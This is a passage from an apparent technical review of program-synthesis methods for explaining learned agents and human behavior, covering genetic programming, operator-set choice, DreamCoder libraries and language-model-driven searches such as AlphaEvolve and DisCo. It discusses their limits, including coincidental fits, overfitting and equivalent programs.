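A program gets credit for a stretch only if it reproduces every action in it. The search starts with stretches of three steps and lengthens them as it succeeds. Getting from three steps to nine took 14 minutes, compared with 208 to 534 minutes for four other methods, two of them based on a language model for code. Genetic programming did worse than the best alternatives on stretches of up to 35 steps, but it could imitate stretches about twice as long.

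To explain an action, Eberhardinger and colleagues highlight the cells that the program checks. They warn that with short stretches of behavior, it is easy to find a program that checks the wrong cells. Suppose the agent goes forward twice and then turns left at a wall. Any other cell that is a wall at the third step but not at the first two gives a rule that fits just as well. If each of the other 24 cells is independently a wall half the time, about three of them fit (24 × 1/8). Over ten steps, the expected number falls to 0.02. Real walls form corridors, so neighboring cells tend to change together, and coincidental matches last for more steps than this estimate suggests. Eberhardinger and colleagues had no test for whether the highlighted cells were the ones that made the agent turn.

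Deliberately chosen inputs can help show what a learned policy responds to. In *Why did you do that?*, Paçacı, Johnson and colleagues (2019) explained a network trained to follow simple traffic rules in a simulated car. They used sensitivity analysis, which measures how the output responds to changes in the input, and built a logic program from the critical examples. For an agent in a maze, someone could put a wall in one cell at a time and see which one makes the agent turn.

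### Several formulas for one agent

Coincidences also affect formulas for whole policies. In *Learning Fast Monomial Orders for Gröbner Basis Computations*, Bunch, Ergür and colleagues (2026) trained agents to help solve systems of polynomial equations. Software often converts such a system into an equivalent one that is easier to solve, called a Gröbner basis, but first it needs a rule for ranking the terms of the polynomials. Every valid ranking leads to a correct answer, but some take far longer than others. The agent uses the exponents in the equations to give each variable a weight, and the weights determine the ranking. On more than 100 artificial systems, the agents beat the default ranking 95 percent of the time.

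Bunch and colleagues then fitted a formula to each of the three weights. For the first they chose

w₁ = 0.0056x₁₅ / (0.418 − (x₄₂ − x₂₁)x₁) + 0.329

where each x is one of more than 50 exponents. If the exponents enter as whole numbers, the fraction works as a switch. When (x₄₂ − x₂₁)x₁ is 0, a larger x₁₅ raises the weight, and when it is 1, a larger x₁₅ lowers it. None of the formulas contains a comparison, so the search may have used division to imitate one.

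The formula doesn't account for much of what the agents do. On the data used for fitting, its root-mean-square error is 0.024, compared with 0.029 for the constant 0.335. In tests, the formulas beat the default ranking on some systems and lost to it on others.

Overfitting or partly arbitrary weights could explain this failure, which Bunch and colleagues take as evidence that the agents exploit geometry too subtle for simple models. They had only about a hundred examples for 50 inputs, and the decision trees they tried fitted the training data closely but did poorly on new systems, which is the usual sign of overfitting. As for the weights, five training runs on a computer vision problem ended with four different orders of the three variables, yet between them they beat the default on 98 percent of test systems. A formula fitted to weights like these would have to reproduce differences that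 hardly affected the agents' performance.

Their positive finding is that both the formulas and the trees use only a few exponents, so a small set of terms may be critical. This may be true, but a 13-node formula can contain at most seven inputs, however many the agent uses. Which exponents appear also depends on where the search stops. For the third weight, the best 27-node and 28-node formulas differ in error by about 1 percent and contain nine exponents each, but they share only two of them.

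### A record that hides the difference

The same thing can happen with perfect data. Suppose the cart-pole agent follows 10θ + ω, and that it always brings the pole back so smoothly that ω equals −4θ in every recorded state. Then 10θ + ω equals 6θ throughout the record, and so does 2θ − ω:

| State | 10θ + ω (the agent) | 6θ | 2θ − ω |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 0.05, ω = −0.2 (recorded) | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
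| θ = −0.02, ω = 0.08 (recorded) | −0.12 | −0.12 | −0.12 |
| θ = 0.1, ω = −0.4 (recorded) | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| θ = 0, ω = 0.2 (after a knock) | 0.2 | 0 | −0.2 |

A search that prefers short programs will return 6θ, which has three nodes instead of five, and a reader will conclude that the agent ignores how fast the pole is moving. But if someone knocks the upright pole to the right, the agent pushes right to catch it. At that moment, 6θ does nothing and 2θ − ω pushes the wrong way.

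If the agent can answer queries, its action in that one state settles the question. More generally, a computer can keep several programs that fit about equally well, find an input on which they disagree, and query the agent there. In *Toward an automated science of the mind*, Jagadish, Rmus and colleagues (2026) discuss the same strategy for experiments on people, accepting that it separates rival models but warning that it tends to lead to edge cases of little theoretical interest. Edge cases may still be the ones that matter when an agent controls something dangerous.

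A researcher who has only a fixed record has weaker options. Holding back part of the record for testing doesn't help in this example, because ω equals −4θ in that part too. The researcher can look for the rare moments just after a disturbance and score the programs on those alone. Checking which inputs move together would at least show that their effects can't be separated using this record. The researcher can also publish all the programs that fit about equally well, so that readers can see which features those programs share.

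### What another operator set would find

Changing the operator set can change the explanation of an agent even when the record of its behavior is good. The π-machine, from *Using Program Induction to Interpret Transition System Dynamics* (2017), could only add, subtract and scale vectors. It modeled a deep Q-network, an early kind of deep reinforcement learning agent, that had learned to play the Atari game Pong. A detector supplied the positions of the ball and both paddles. The search found its best program in about two minutes, using data from a single game.

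The second-best program moves the paddle in proportion to its vertical distance from the ball. The best program is nearly the same, but it weights the paddle's position slightly more than the ball's. This changes where the paddle stops. With weights of 1.1 and 1, for example, and the ball at 110, the paddle comes to rest at 100. The researchers interpret the larger weight as damping, and as a sign that the network had learned the dynamics of the paddle. That is doubtful, because damping opposes motion and a program that uses only current positions has no information about motion.

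When used to play, the program averaged 11.1 points over 100 games, compared with 18.9 for a network of this kind. The researchers attribute the gap to the detector, which misses some of what the network detects. The program lacked the ball's velocity, which a player needs to aim for where the ball is going, and this could explain part of the gap.

The operator set limits the explanation in a more basic way. Programs built from those three operations can only describe a Pong player as a weighted sum of positions. If the network waited until the ball had crossed the middle of the screen, no program could express that, because it requires a comparison. The racing programs all looked like PID controllers for a similar reason. Jagadish and colleagues make the general point that "no search procedure can discover what the representation forbids," writing about the languages in which computers design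 experiments.

In the extreme case, an operator set allows only one program. In a smaller version of their simulated world, Wang and colleagues let creatures describe themselves only as "always go where there is most grass", then retrained each creature's network on the actions this formula gives. The creatures lived longer, presumably because the formula is a good policy. But it was worthless as a description of the creatures, since every creature got the same one. With the full grammar and a larger world, retraining on the formulas did not make the creatures live longer.

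Distilling the same agent twice, once into equations and once into rules, would show which conclusions depend on the operator set. For example, if neither program for the age-driven creature used the grass below it, a reader could be fairly confident that the creature ignores that grass. The table from the phone network comes close to such a test, but it compares only rewards.

### Same actions, different computation

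A program that agrees with the agent on every possible input may still compute its actions differently. The formulas θ² − 1 and (θ − 1)(θ + 1) always give the same result, so no experiment on inputs and actions can show which one an agent uses. Jagadish and colleagues describe this problem for models of human choice and suggest using brain recordings to narrow down the models. Two models may predict the same choices but assume different internal quantities, such as the value a person puts on each option, and the recordings may fit one model better than the other.

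The equivalent test is much easier for a neural network whose weights are available. The age-driven creature's network ends with five output units, one for each action, and the creature takes the action whose unit is most active. This last step really is an argmax, so if the rest of the formula also matches the network, the unit for "down" should become more active with age, and the units for left, up and right should vary with the grass in their directions. Anyone with the weights could check this in minutes. If the units behaved differently, the formula would still predict the creature's actions on random inputs, but it might be little use for predicting its descendants' actions, because mutation changes the weights.

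## Operator sets that are evolved, learned or left open

The Pong programs could describe their agent only as a weighted sum of positions, because the search could only add, subtract and scale. Instead of guessing which primitives an agent's policy needs, researchers can let a computer choose the operator set, let the search build new primitives as it runs, or have a language model write programs in an ordinary programming language without a fixed list of operators.

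### Evolving the set

In *Interpretable policy derivation for reinforcement learning based on evolutionary feature synthesis* (2020), researchers at East China Normal University evolve the operator set that they use to extract policies from trained networks. Their method starts from 19 operators, including the remainder after division, the cube root and three logarithms. Each candidate set is a string of 19 bits, with a 1 for every operator it includes, so there are 2¹⁹ = 524,288 possible sets. A genetic algorithm recombines and mutates the strings. It scores each set by running a shortened policy search with those operators and measuring the reward that the resulting policy earns.

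The policy search imitates the network. For each action, it builds up to ten small expressions and fits a weighted sum of them to the record, with a target of 1 where the network chose that action and 0 elsewhere. The policy then takes the action with the highest sum.

All four evolved sets kept +, −, × and ÷. They differed in the rest:

| Task | Other operators selected |
|---|---|
| Cart-pole | remainder, logistic, ln, log₂, log₁₀, square |
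| Mountain car | ln, log₂, square root, cube root, sine |
| Two-link arm | max, ln, square, square root, sine, cosine |
| Industrial benchmark | remainder, min, log₂, square, sine, abs |

These sets can include operators that the task doesn't need. The cart-pole set contains all three logarithms, which differ only by a constant factor. The method fits a weight to every expression, so two of them are redundant and probably survived because they did little harm.

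Policies built from the evolved sets earned more reward than policies built without this selection, and more than the networks they copied, but they matched the networks' actions less closely, especially on cart-pole. The researchers suggest that unsuitable operators can fit the record well without capturing the real pattern. However, the selection made the policies worse for explaining the network, because it gave up fidelity for reward. Scoring each set by its fidelity on held-out states instead would be a simple change and would not require running any policy in the environment.

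The study also weakens the case against imitation. Its imitating formulas could control the industrial benchmark, whereas those of Hein and colleagues could not. However, the study's formulas only had to choose among 27 fixed operations. The network they imitated had used just five of these, so they never tried the others.

### Growing the set

DreamCoder, a program search system from 2021, adds primitives as it finds programs. It turns fragments that recur in successful programs into functions that later programs can call. It accepts a new function if this reduces the combined length of the function library and all the programs rewritten to use it.

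Suppose ten programs each contain this fragment, with a different cell and object each time:

if(cell = object, turn left, go forward)

A six-node expression written out ten times takes 60 nodes. Defining it once as f0(cell, object) takes six nodes, and each of the ten calls takes three, for a total of 36. The next search can then use f0 as a single step, which allows it to reach longer programs.

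In *Learning of Generalizable and Interpretable Knowledge in Grid-Based Reinforcement Learning Environments*, Eberhardinger, Maucher and Maghsudi (2023) applied DreamCoder to agents in a maze and in small versions of the Atari games Asterix and Space Invaders. The starting primitives were much like those in the later genetic programming study by Eberhardinger, Rupp and colleagues, and both studies moved gradually from short stretches of behavior to longer ones. In the maze, DreamCoder added 17 functions, one of which calls seven others. It added 15 in Space Invaders and only four in Asterix.

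The fragment f0 is one of the functions from the maze. It sits at the bottom of a program that reproduces 24 of the agent's actions in a row. With the library, that program is a single call:

f5(map, 0, if(direction = 3, goal, empty), 3)

It looks simple, but to understand it a reader has to open f5, which contains f4, which contains f3, and so on down to f0. Worked through by hand, it comes to this:

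- If the cell ahead is a wall, turn left.
- If the cell ahead and the cell to the left are both empty, and so is a cell three steps ahead and two to the left, also turn left.
- Otherwise go forward.

(When the agent faces direction 3, the distant cell has to contain the goal instead of being empty.) Most of this makes sense for an agent that turns at walls and takes openings on its left. The condition on the distant cell may be a coincidence of those 24 steps.

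The library did reveal something about the agent, but its functions had to be translated first. Eberhardinger and colleagues did not test whether other people could read the functions. Descriptive names such as "left_if_open" would help, since a reader can't tell what a function does from "f5".

The experiments tested whether a library helps by having a small language model, trained on random programs, search once with the original primitives and once with a growing library. The library helped in the maze but hurt in both games. In Space Invaders, the model used library functions even where the original primitives gave a simpler program. In the maze, the model's library grew to 27 functions, many of them near-duplicates, compared with 17 for DreamCoder. Eberhardinger and colleagues suggest making complex functions less likely to be drawn, and deleting functions may also be necessary.

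### General primitives for flocks and opinions

Another way to avoid guessing is to supply many general operators and none specific to the subject. *Learning Interpretable Logic for Agent-Based Models from Domain Independent Primitives* (2023) tried this on agent-based models, which simulate a crowd by giving every member the same simple rule. Earlier searches of this kind used about four to six operators, often designed for the problem. This one used 23 operators on two-dimensional vectors to model a flock of birds, and 13 on ordinary numbers to model opinions.

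In both cases the researchers wrote the true rule themselves, recorded what it did, and had genetic programming look for a rule that did the same. The flock had 1,400 birds over 25 time steps, or 35,000 pairs of input and output. Each bird adds up four influences and then flies at a fixed speed in the resulting direction. Because the speed is fixed, only the ratios of the weights matter. Collecting the terms in the evolved program and scaling both rules to the same size gives:

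| Influence | True rule | Evolved rule |
|---|---|---|
| Own velocity | 0.875 | 0.874 |
| Neighbors' velocity | 1 | 1 |
| Position of the closest birds | −0.094 | −0.098 |
| Position of the wider group | 0.0047 | 0.0047 |

The search recovered the rule almost exactly, but in a scrambled form that adds the same inputs in several places. Nine other runs also fitted the data closely.

Although the operators were general, the program's inputs were specific to flocking. They included the average positions and velocities of neighboring birds, already computed at two distances, and these averages make up much of a theory of flocking. The vector set also includes an operator that rescales a vector to length one, and one of the largest drops in error came when the search began to use it. The study shows that general operators can be enough when a person chooses the inputs well. It did not include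 the same search with specialized operators, so it does not show how the two kinds of operators compare.

The opinion model was harder. Two people hold opinions between 0 and 1. If the opinions differ by less than 0.2, the first person moves halfway toward the second, who then moves halfway toward the first person's new opinion. Otherwise nothing changes. With x for the difference, the condition is |x| < 0.2, and the operator set contained both abs and <. One successful run tested this instead:

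|x⁴ − |0.0225x⁵ + 0.0225x³ − 0.00397x|| < 0.001

For opinions between 0 and 1, this holds almost exactly when |x| is below 0.2. The 0.001 is the tolerance built into the "equal" primitive, so it doesn't appear in the program. Another run found a perfect rule that tests whether 1/x² is above 25, which is equivalent to |x| being below 0.2. When the opinions are too far apart, that program divides by about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ where a person would write 0.

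The researchers could recognize the answer because they already knew it, but someone studying real people might have mistaken the fifth-degree polynomial for a discovery about psychology. Three of the ten repeat runs got stuck and never found a good rule. None of those three computed the difference between the opinions, which every successful run did within its first few lines.

A length penalty on every instruction stopped progress at once, probably because the search deleted idle code that later mutations could have used. Penalizing only the instructions that affect the output avoided this problem. It also gave a shorter opinion rule, with nine working instructions, but had no clear effect on the flock.

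### Leaving the language open

Since 2025, several groups have dropped the list and had language models write Python. Python can express anything a computer can calculate, so sufficiency is no longer a concern. The search still resembles genetic programming:

1. The computer shows a language model a description of the task and some of the best programs so far.
2. The model writes a changed program that it expects to do better.
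3. The computer fits the program's free numbers to each subject's choices and scores its predictions.
4. Good programs go back into the pool.

The language model replaces blind crossover and mutation. It rarely produces expressions like x − x or adds a truth value to a speed, and it can introduce a whole learning rule in one step.

Castro, Tomasev and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior*, used this method on people and animals that repeatedly choose between options with uncertain rewards. For each of the three species, the programs predicted choices better than the best models scientists had built by hand. In a preliminary report on rats, *Automated Discovery of Interpretable Cognitive Programs underlying Reward-guided behavior* (2025), a simple neural network still predicted much better than the programs.

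A successor, *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* (Kasenberg, Castro and colleagues, 2026), closed most of that gap. It used AlphaEvolve, a stronger search of the same kind, on five data sets from people, rats, flies and monkeys. On average, the best programs predicted choices about as well as recurrent networks. But they were long and repetitive, so a second stage used the language model to simplify them without letting the fit drop below a set threshold. At the lowest threshold, the programs were simpler than the hand-built models. Nearly all the programs at every threshold still predicted choices better than those models.

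One model that Kasenberg and colleagues discovered describes how people choose among four options. Standard models move the value of the chosen option toward each new reward. In this model, the latest reward replaces the old value, while the values of the other options drift toward the recent average. The model predicts that a high reward on the last turn should make a person repeat the choice. Oddly, it also predicts that high rewards before that should make the person switch, because they have raised the values of the other options. The researchers went back to the data and found this pattern.

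They nearly missed it because, on first reading, the program seemed to contain the standard nudging rule. Only automatic tests that removed parts of the code showed that overwriting worked as well. Writing a program in familiar terms makes it easy to read but also easy to misread.

The discovered rule needs only arithmetic and a few stored values, so a fixed operator set with memory, like that of de Vries and colleagues, could express something close to it. In this case the language model may have contributed more to finding the rule than Python did to expressing it.

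### People and language models at rock-paper-scissors

*Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) used AlphaEvolve to compare two kinds of black box, people and language models. In its data, 411 people and four language models from 2025, since superseded, played 300-round games of rock-paper-scissors against simple computer opponents. A player can beat most of these opponents by spotting a pattern, such as always playing the move that would have beaten one's last move.

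The search had two goals, a good fit and low Halstead effort, an old measure from software engineering of how much work it takes to understand a program. Let n₁ and n₂ be the numbers of different operators and operands in the program, and N₁ and N₂ the total numbers of times they appear. Then

effort = (N₁ + N₂) × log₂(n₁ + n₂) × (n₁ / 2) × (N₂ / n₂)

The first two factors measure length, adjusted upward for a large vocabulary. The other two rise with the number of different operators and with how often the program reuses its operands. The cart-pole formula 10θ + ω has an effort of about 12, and the rule if(θ > 0, 1, −1) about 16. But sin(sin(sin θ)) has an effort of only 2, because it repeats one operator on one variable. The survey of formula readers by Virgolin and colleagues led to the opposite ranking. Halstead effort is a reasonable way to penalize bloated code, but it doesn't measure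 how hard each operation is to follow. This matters more in Python than in a fixed operator set, because one library call can hide any amount of calculation.

From each Pareto front, the researchers took the simplest program whose fit was within 0.005 of the best. All the selected programs keep two kinds of record: how well the player's own moves have paid off, and what the opponent tends to do. They differ mainly in the size of the second record:

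| Player | What the program tracks about the opponent | Numbers stored |
|---|---|---|
| People | how often it plays each move | 3 |
| GPT OSS 120B | how often it plays each move | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro | how often each move follows each previous move | 9 |
| GPT 5.1 | a table with one more dimension | 27 |

An opponent that cycles through rock, paper and scissors plays each move a third of the time, so the three-number record shows no pattern, while the nine-number record shows that paper always follows rock. This difference fits the game results, in which the two Gemini models and GPT 5.1 found patterns sooner and won more often than people did. The program for people can also explain how people eventually reached similar win rates. Its record of payoffs depends on both players' previous moves, so it can learn to beat a cycling opponent without predicting the opponent's next move.

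The difference between people and these three models is well supported, since the program for people predicted the models' choices worse than the models' own programs did, and vice versa. The difference between 9 and 27 numbers is less well supported, because the programs for GPT 5.1 and the two Gemini models could be swapped with little or no loss of fit. The table therefore doesn't establish that GPT 5.1 uses information from further back. Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues treat the programs as hypotheses rather than as accounts of what happens inside the players.

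### A language model that searches a fixed language

A language model can be used with a fixed language. LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, kept the primitives fixed and used the model only to search. The subjects attempted puzzles from ARC, in which a few pairs of colored grids illustrate a hidden rule and the solver applies the rule to a new grid. LeGris and colleagues wanted to explain the subjects' wrong answers.

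Each puzzle had a correct program, written in a language of grid operations such as mirroring, rotating and picking the rarest color. Given the correct program and one wrong answer, a language model proposed changes to a few lines. The computer ran each changed program and kept it only if its output matched the wrong answer in every cell.

This worked for 49 percent of the human errors considered and about half of the errors by language models. In one puzzle, the solver must find which of eight rotations and reflections fits the surrounding cells. Some people apparently just mirrored the pattern, and a program that does the same reproduces their answer with 14 fewer lines.

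LeGris and colleagues also compared the language model with an exhaustive search. On the puzzles with hand-written programs, they tried all of the more than 16 million ways to change a single line. This search explained 26 percent of the human errors, compared with 52 percent for the language model. The model had the advantage of being able to change several lines at once, which would take too much computation in an exhaustive search. With only 15 proposals per error, the model found 89 percent of the matching programs that the exhaustive search had found.

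The procedure can shorten a program but never lengthen it, so the finding that wrong rules are simple could be an artifact. LeGris and colleagues therefore ran the same procedure on correct answers. Those programs were 5 percent shorter than the originals, while the programs for human errors were 19 percent shorter. This comparison supports the finding for the errors they could reproduce. Errors from people who invented a rule more complicated than the right one would mostly be in the half that remains unexplained.

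### Putting limits back

An open language allows programs that no scientist would accept. For example, if a program must predict each of a person's choices and receives the full list of those choices as input, the most accurate program looks up the answer. With a fixed operator set, a designer can prevent this by leaving future observations out of the terminals. The required form of AlphaEvolve's rock-paper-scissors programs imposes a similar restriction, because each call receives only the latest round and the program's own memory.

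*DisCo*, from Kwon, Seo and Lee (2026), in *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models*, restores such limits with two filters. The Validator rejects a program if any of these is true:

- It gives different predictions for the same input.
- It uses the choice it is supposed to predict.
- Its predictions change when the computer scrambles later data.
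- It counts backward from the end of a list, which in Python would let the first prediction read the last observation.

The Cleaner looks for free parameters that rise and fall together across people, or that hardly vary between people. It then prompts the language model to merge or remove them, and keeps the simpler program if it fits about as well. This matters when researchers want to interpret a parameter as, say, a person's learning rate, because two parameters that can compensate for each other mean little separately.

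Kwon and colleagues tested *DisCo* on planning, learning and memory tasks. The search started either from a bare template or from the hand-built model. The table shows average scores on new participants, where lower is better and each free parameter adds a penalty.

| Task | Hand-built model | *DisCo*, bare start | *DisCo*, hand-built start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 255.2 | 240.5 | 221.3 |
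| Learning | 76.1 | 70.6 | 74.5 |
| Memory | 61.8 | 52.0 | 56.0 |

Each run tried 200 programs, compared with about a million in Hein and colleagues' genetic search. When Kwon and colleagues removed the Validator, the programs tended to break the rules and their numbers were less consistently related to separate measures of the participants' cognition, problems that a good fit alone would not have revealed.

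SPICE, from *Automated Discovery of Sparse and Interpretable Cognitive Equations*, limits its equations to a list of terms set in advance. It first trains recurrent networks to predict people's choices, then describes how the networks' internal quantities change, using as few of the listed terms as possible. The second step belongs to the SINDy family of methods, which *Discovering dynamical laws for speech gestures* (2025) explains in detail. The user supplies the candidate terms, and the computer searches for weights, most of them zero, that fit the changes well.

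Take a learner who keeps an estimate v of how good an option is and receives a reward r. If the candidates are 1, v, r, v² and vr, a successful search might return

change in v = 0 × 1 − 0.3v + 0.3r + 0 × v² + 0 × vr

This is 0.3(r − v), the standard nudging rule. The terms serve as the operator set, and the search can't combine them further. If the true rule contains √r, no choice of weights will give it exactly.

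In simulations, SPICE recovered both the form and the parameter values of known learning rules. On data from people choosing between two options, its equations fitted better than existing models. The equations for participants with depression also had a different structure, lacking a non-linear term that governs exploration. A missing term is a more specific claim than a difference in one parameter value, and SPICE can make it only because the equations share a list of terms.

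A short equation can still be hard to interpret. *On the definition and importance of interpretability in scientific machine learning* (2025) argues that sparse equations are uninterpretable without prior knowledge, and become interpretable once someone can derive them from basic principles. The rule 0.3(r − v) is easy to read because psychologists already know the concept of prediction error, the gap between the reward and what the learner expected. The rule 0.3v²r would be just as short, but it would mean nothing to them yet.

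### Preferences over programs

According to Jagadish and colleagues, language models search very broadly but inherit biases from their training data, while symbolic regression follows the data but can express less. A fixed set also favors some programs, as the chains of one-input primitives showed, but anyone with the list of operators and the rules for drawing from it can calculate by how much. Nobody can calculate this for a language model, and the preference may change when a new model replaces the old one.

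The preference seems to matter. Castro Rivadeneira and colleagues got better programs for the rats when the prompt described the data and suggested reinforcement learning, the standard theory of learning from reward. In *DisCo*, starting from the textbook model improved the result for planning but worsened it for learning and memory. The wording of a prompt and the choice of a first program therefore partly determine which programs the search finds, as an operator set does, and researchers should report them just as carefully.

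The rock-paper-scissors programs raise the same question. Nearly all the programs on the fronts for people and Gemini 2.5 Pro learn the values of actions. Perhaps both kinds of player learn values, or perhaps a model trained on decades of psychology writes such programs whatever the data. A good fit can't settle this if several kinds of program fit equally well. One could run the search on simulated players that don't learn values and see whether the resulting programs still do. The closest any of these studies comes to such a test is the control by LeGris and colleagues, which measured how much their procedure shortens programs by itself.

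When genetic programming recovers a flocking rule from 23 general operators, the rule must have come from the data and the inputs. The same result from a language model is weaker evidence that the method can infer rules from data, because the model could have memorized the rule in training. The flocking model is famous, and its code is widely available online.

None of these studies made the comparison that would help most. It would give the same record of an agent and equal computing time to a search with a fixed operator set and to a language model writing Python, then ask readers to predict the agent's behavior from each resulting program. A third search, using a language model restricted to the fixed set, would separate the benefit of a better search from the benefit of a richer language. Kasenberg and colleagues judged the readability of their programs themselves, and often could not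 fully understand the most detailed of their simplified programs.
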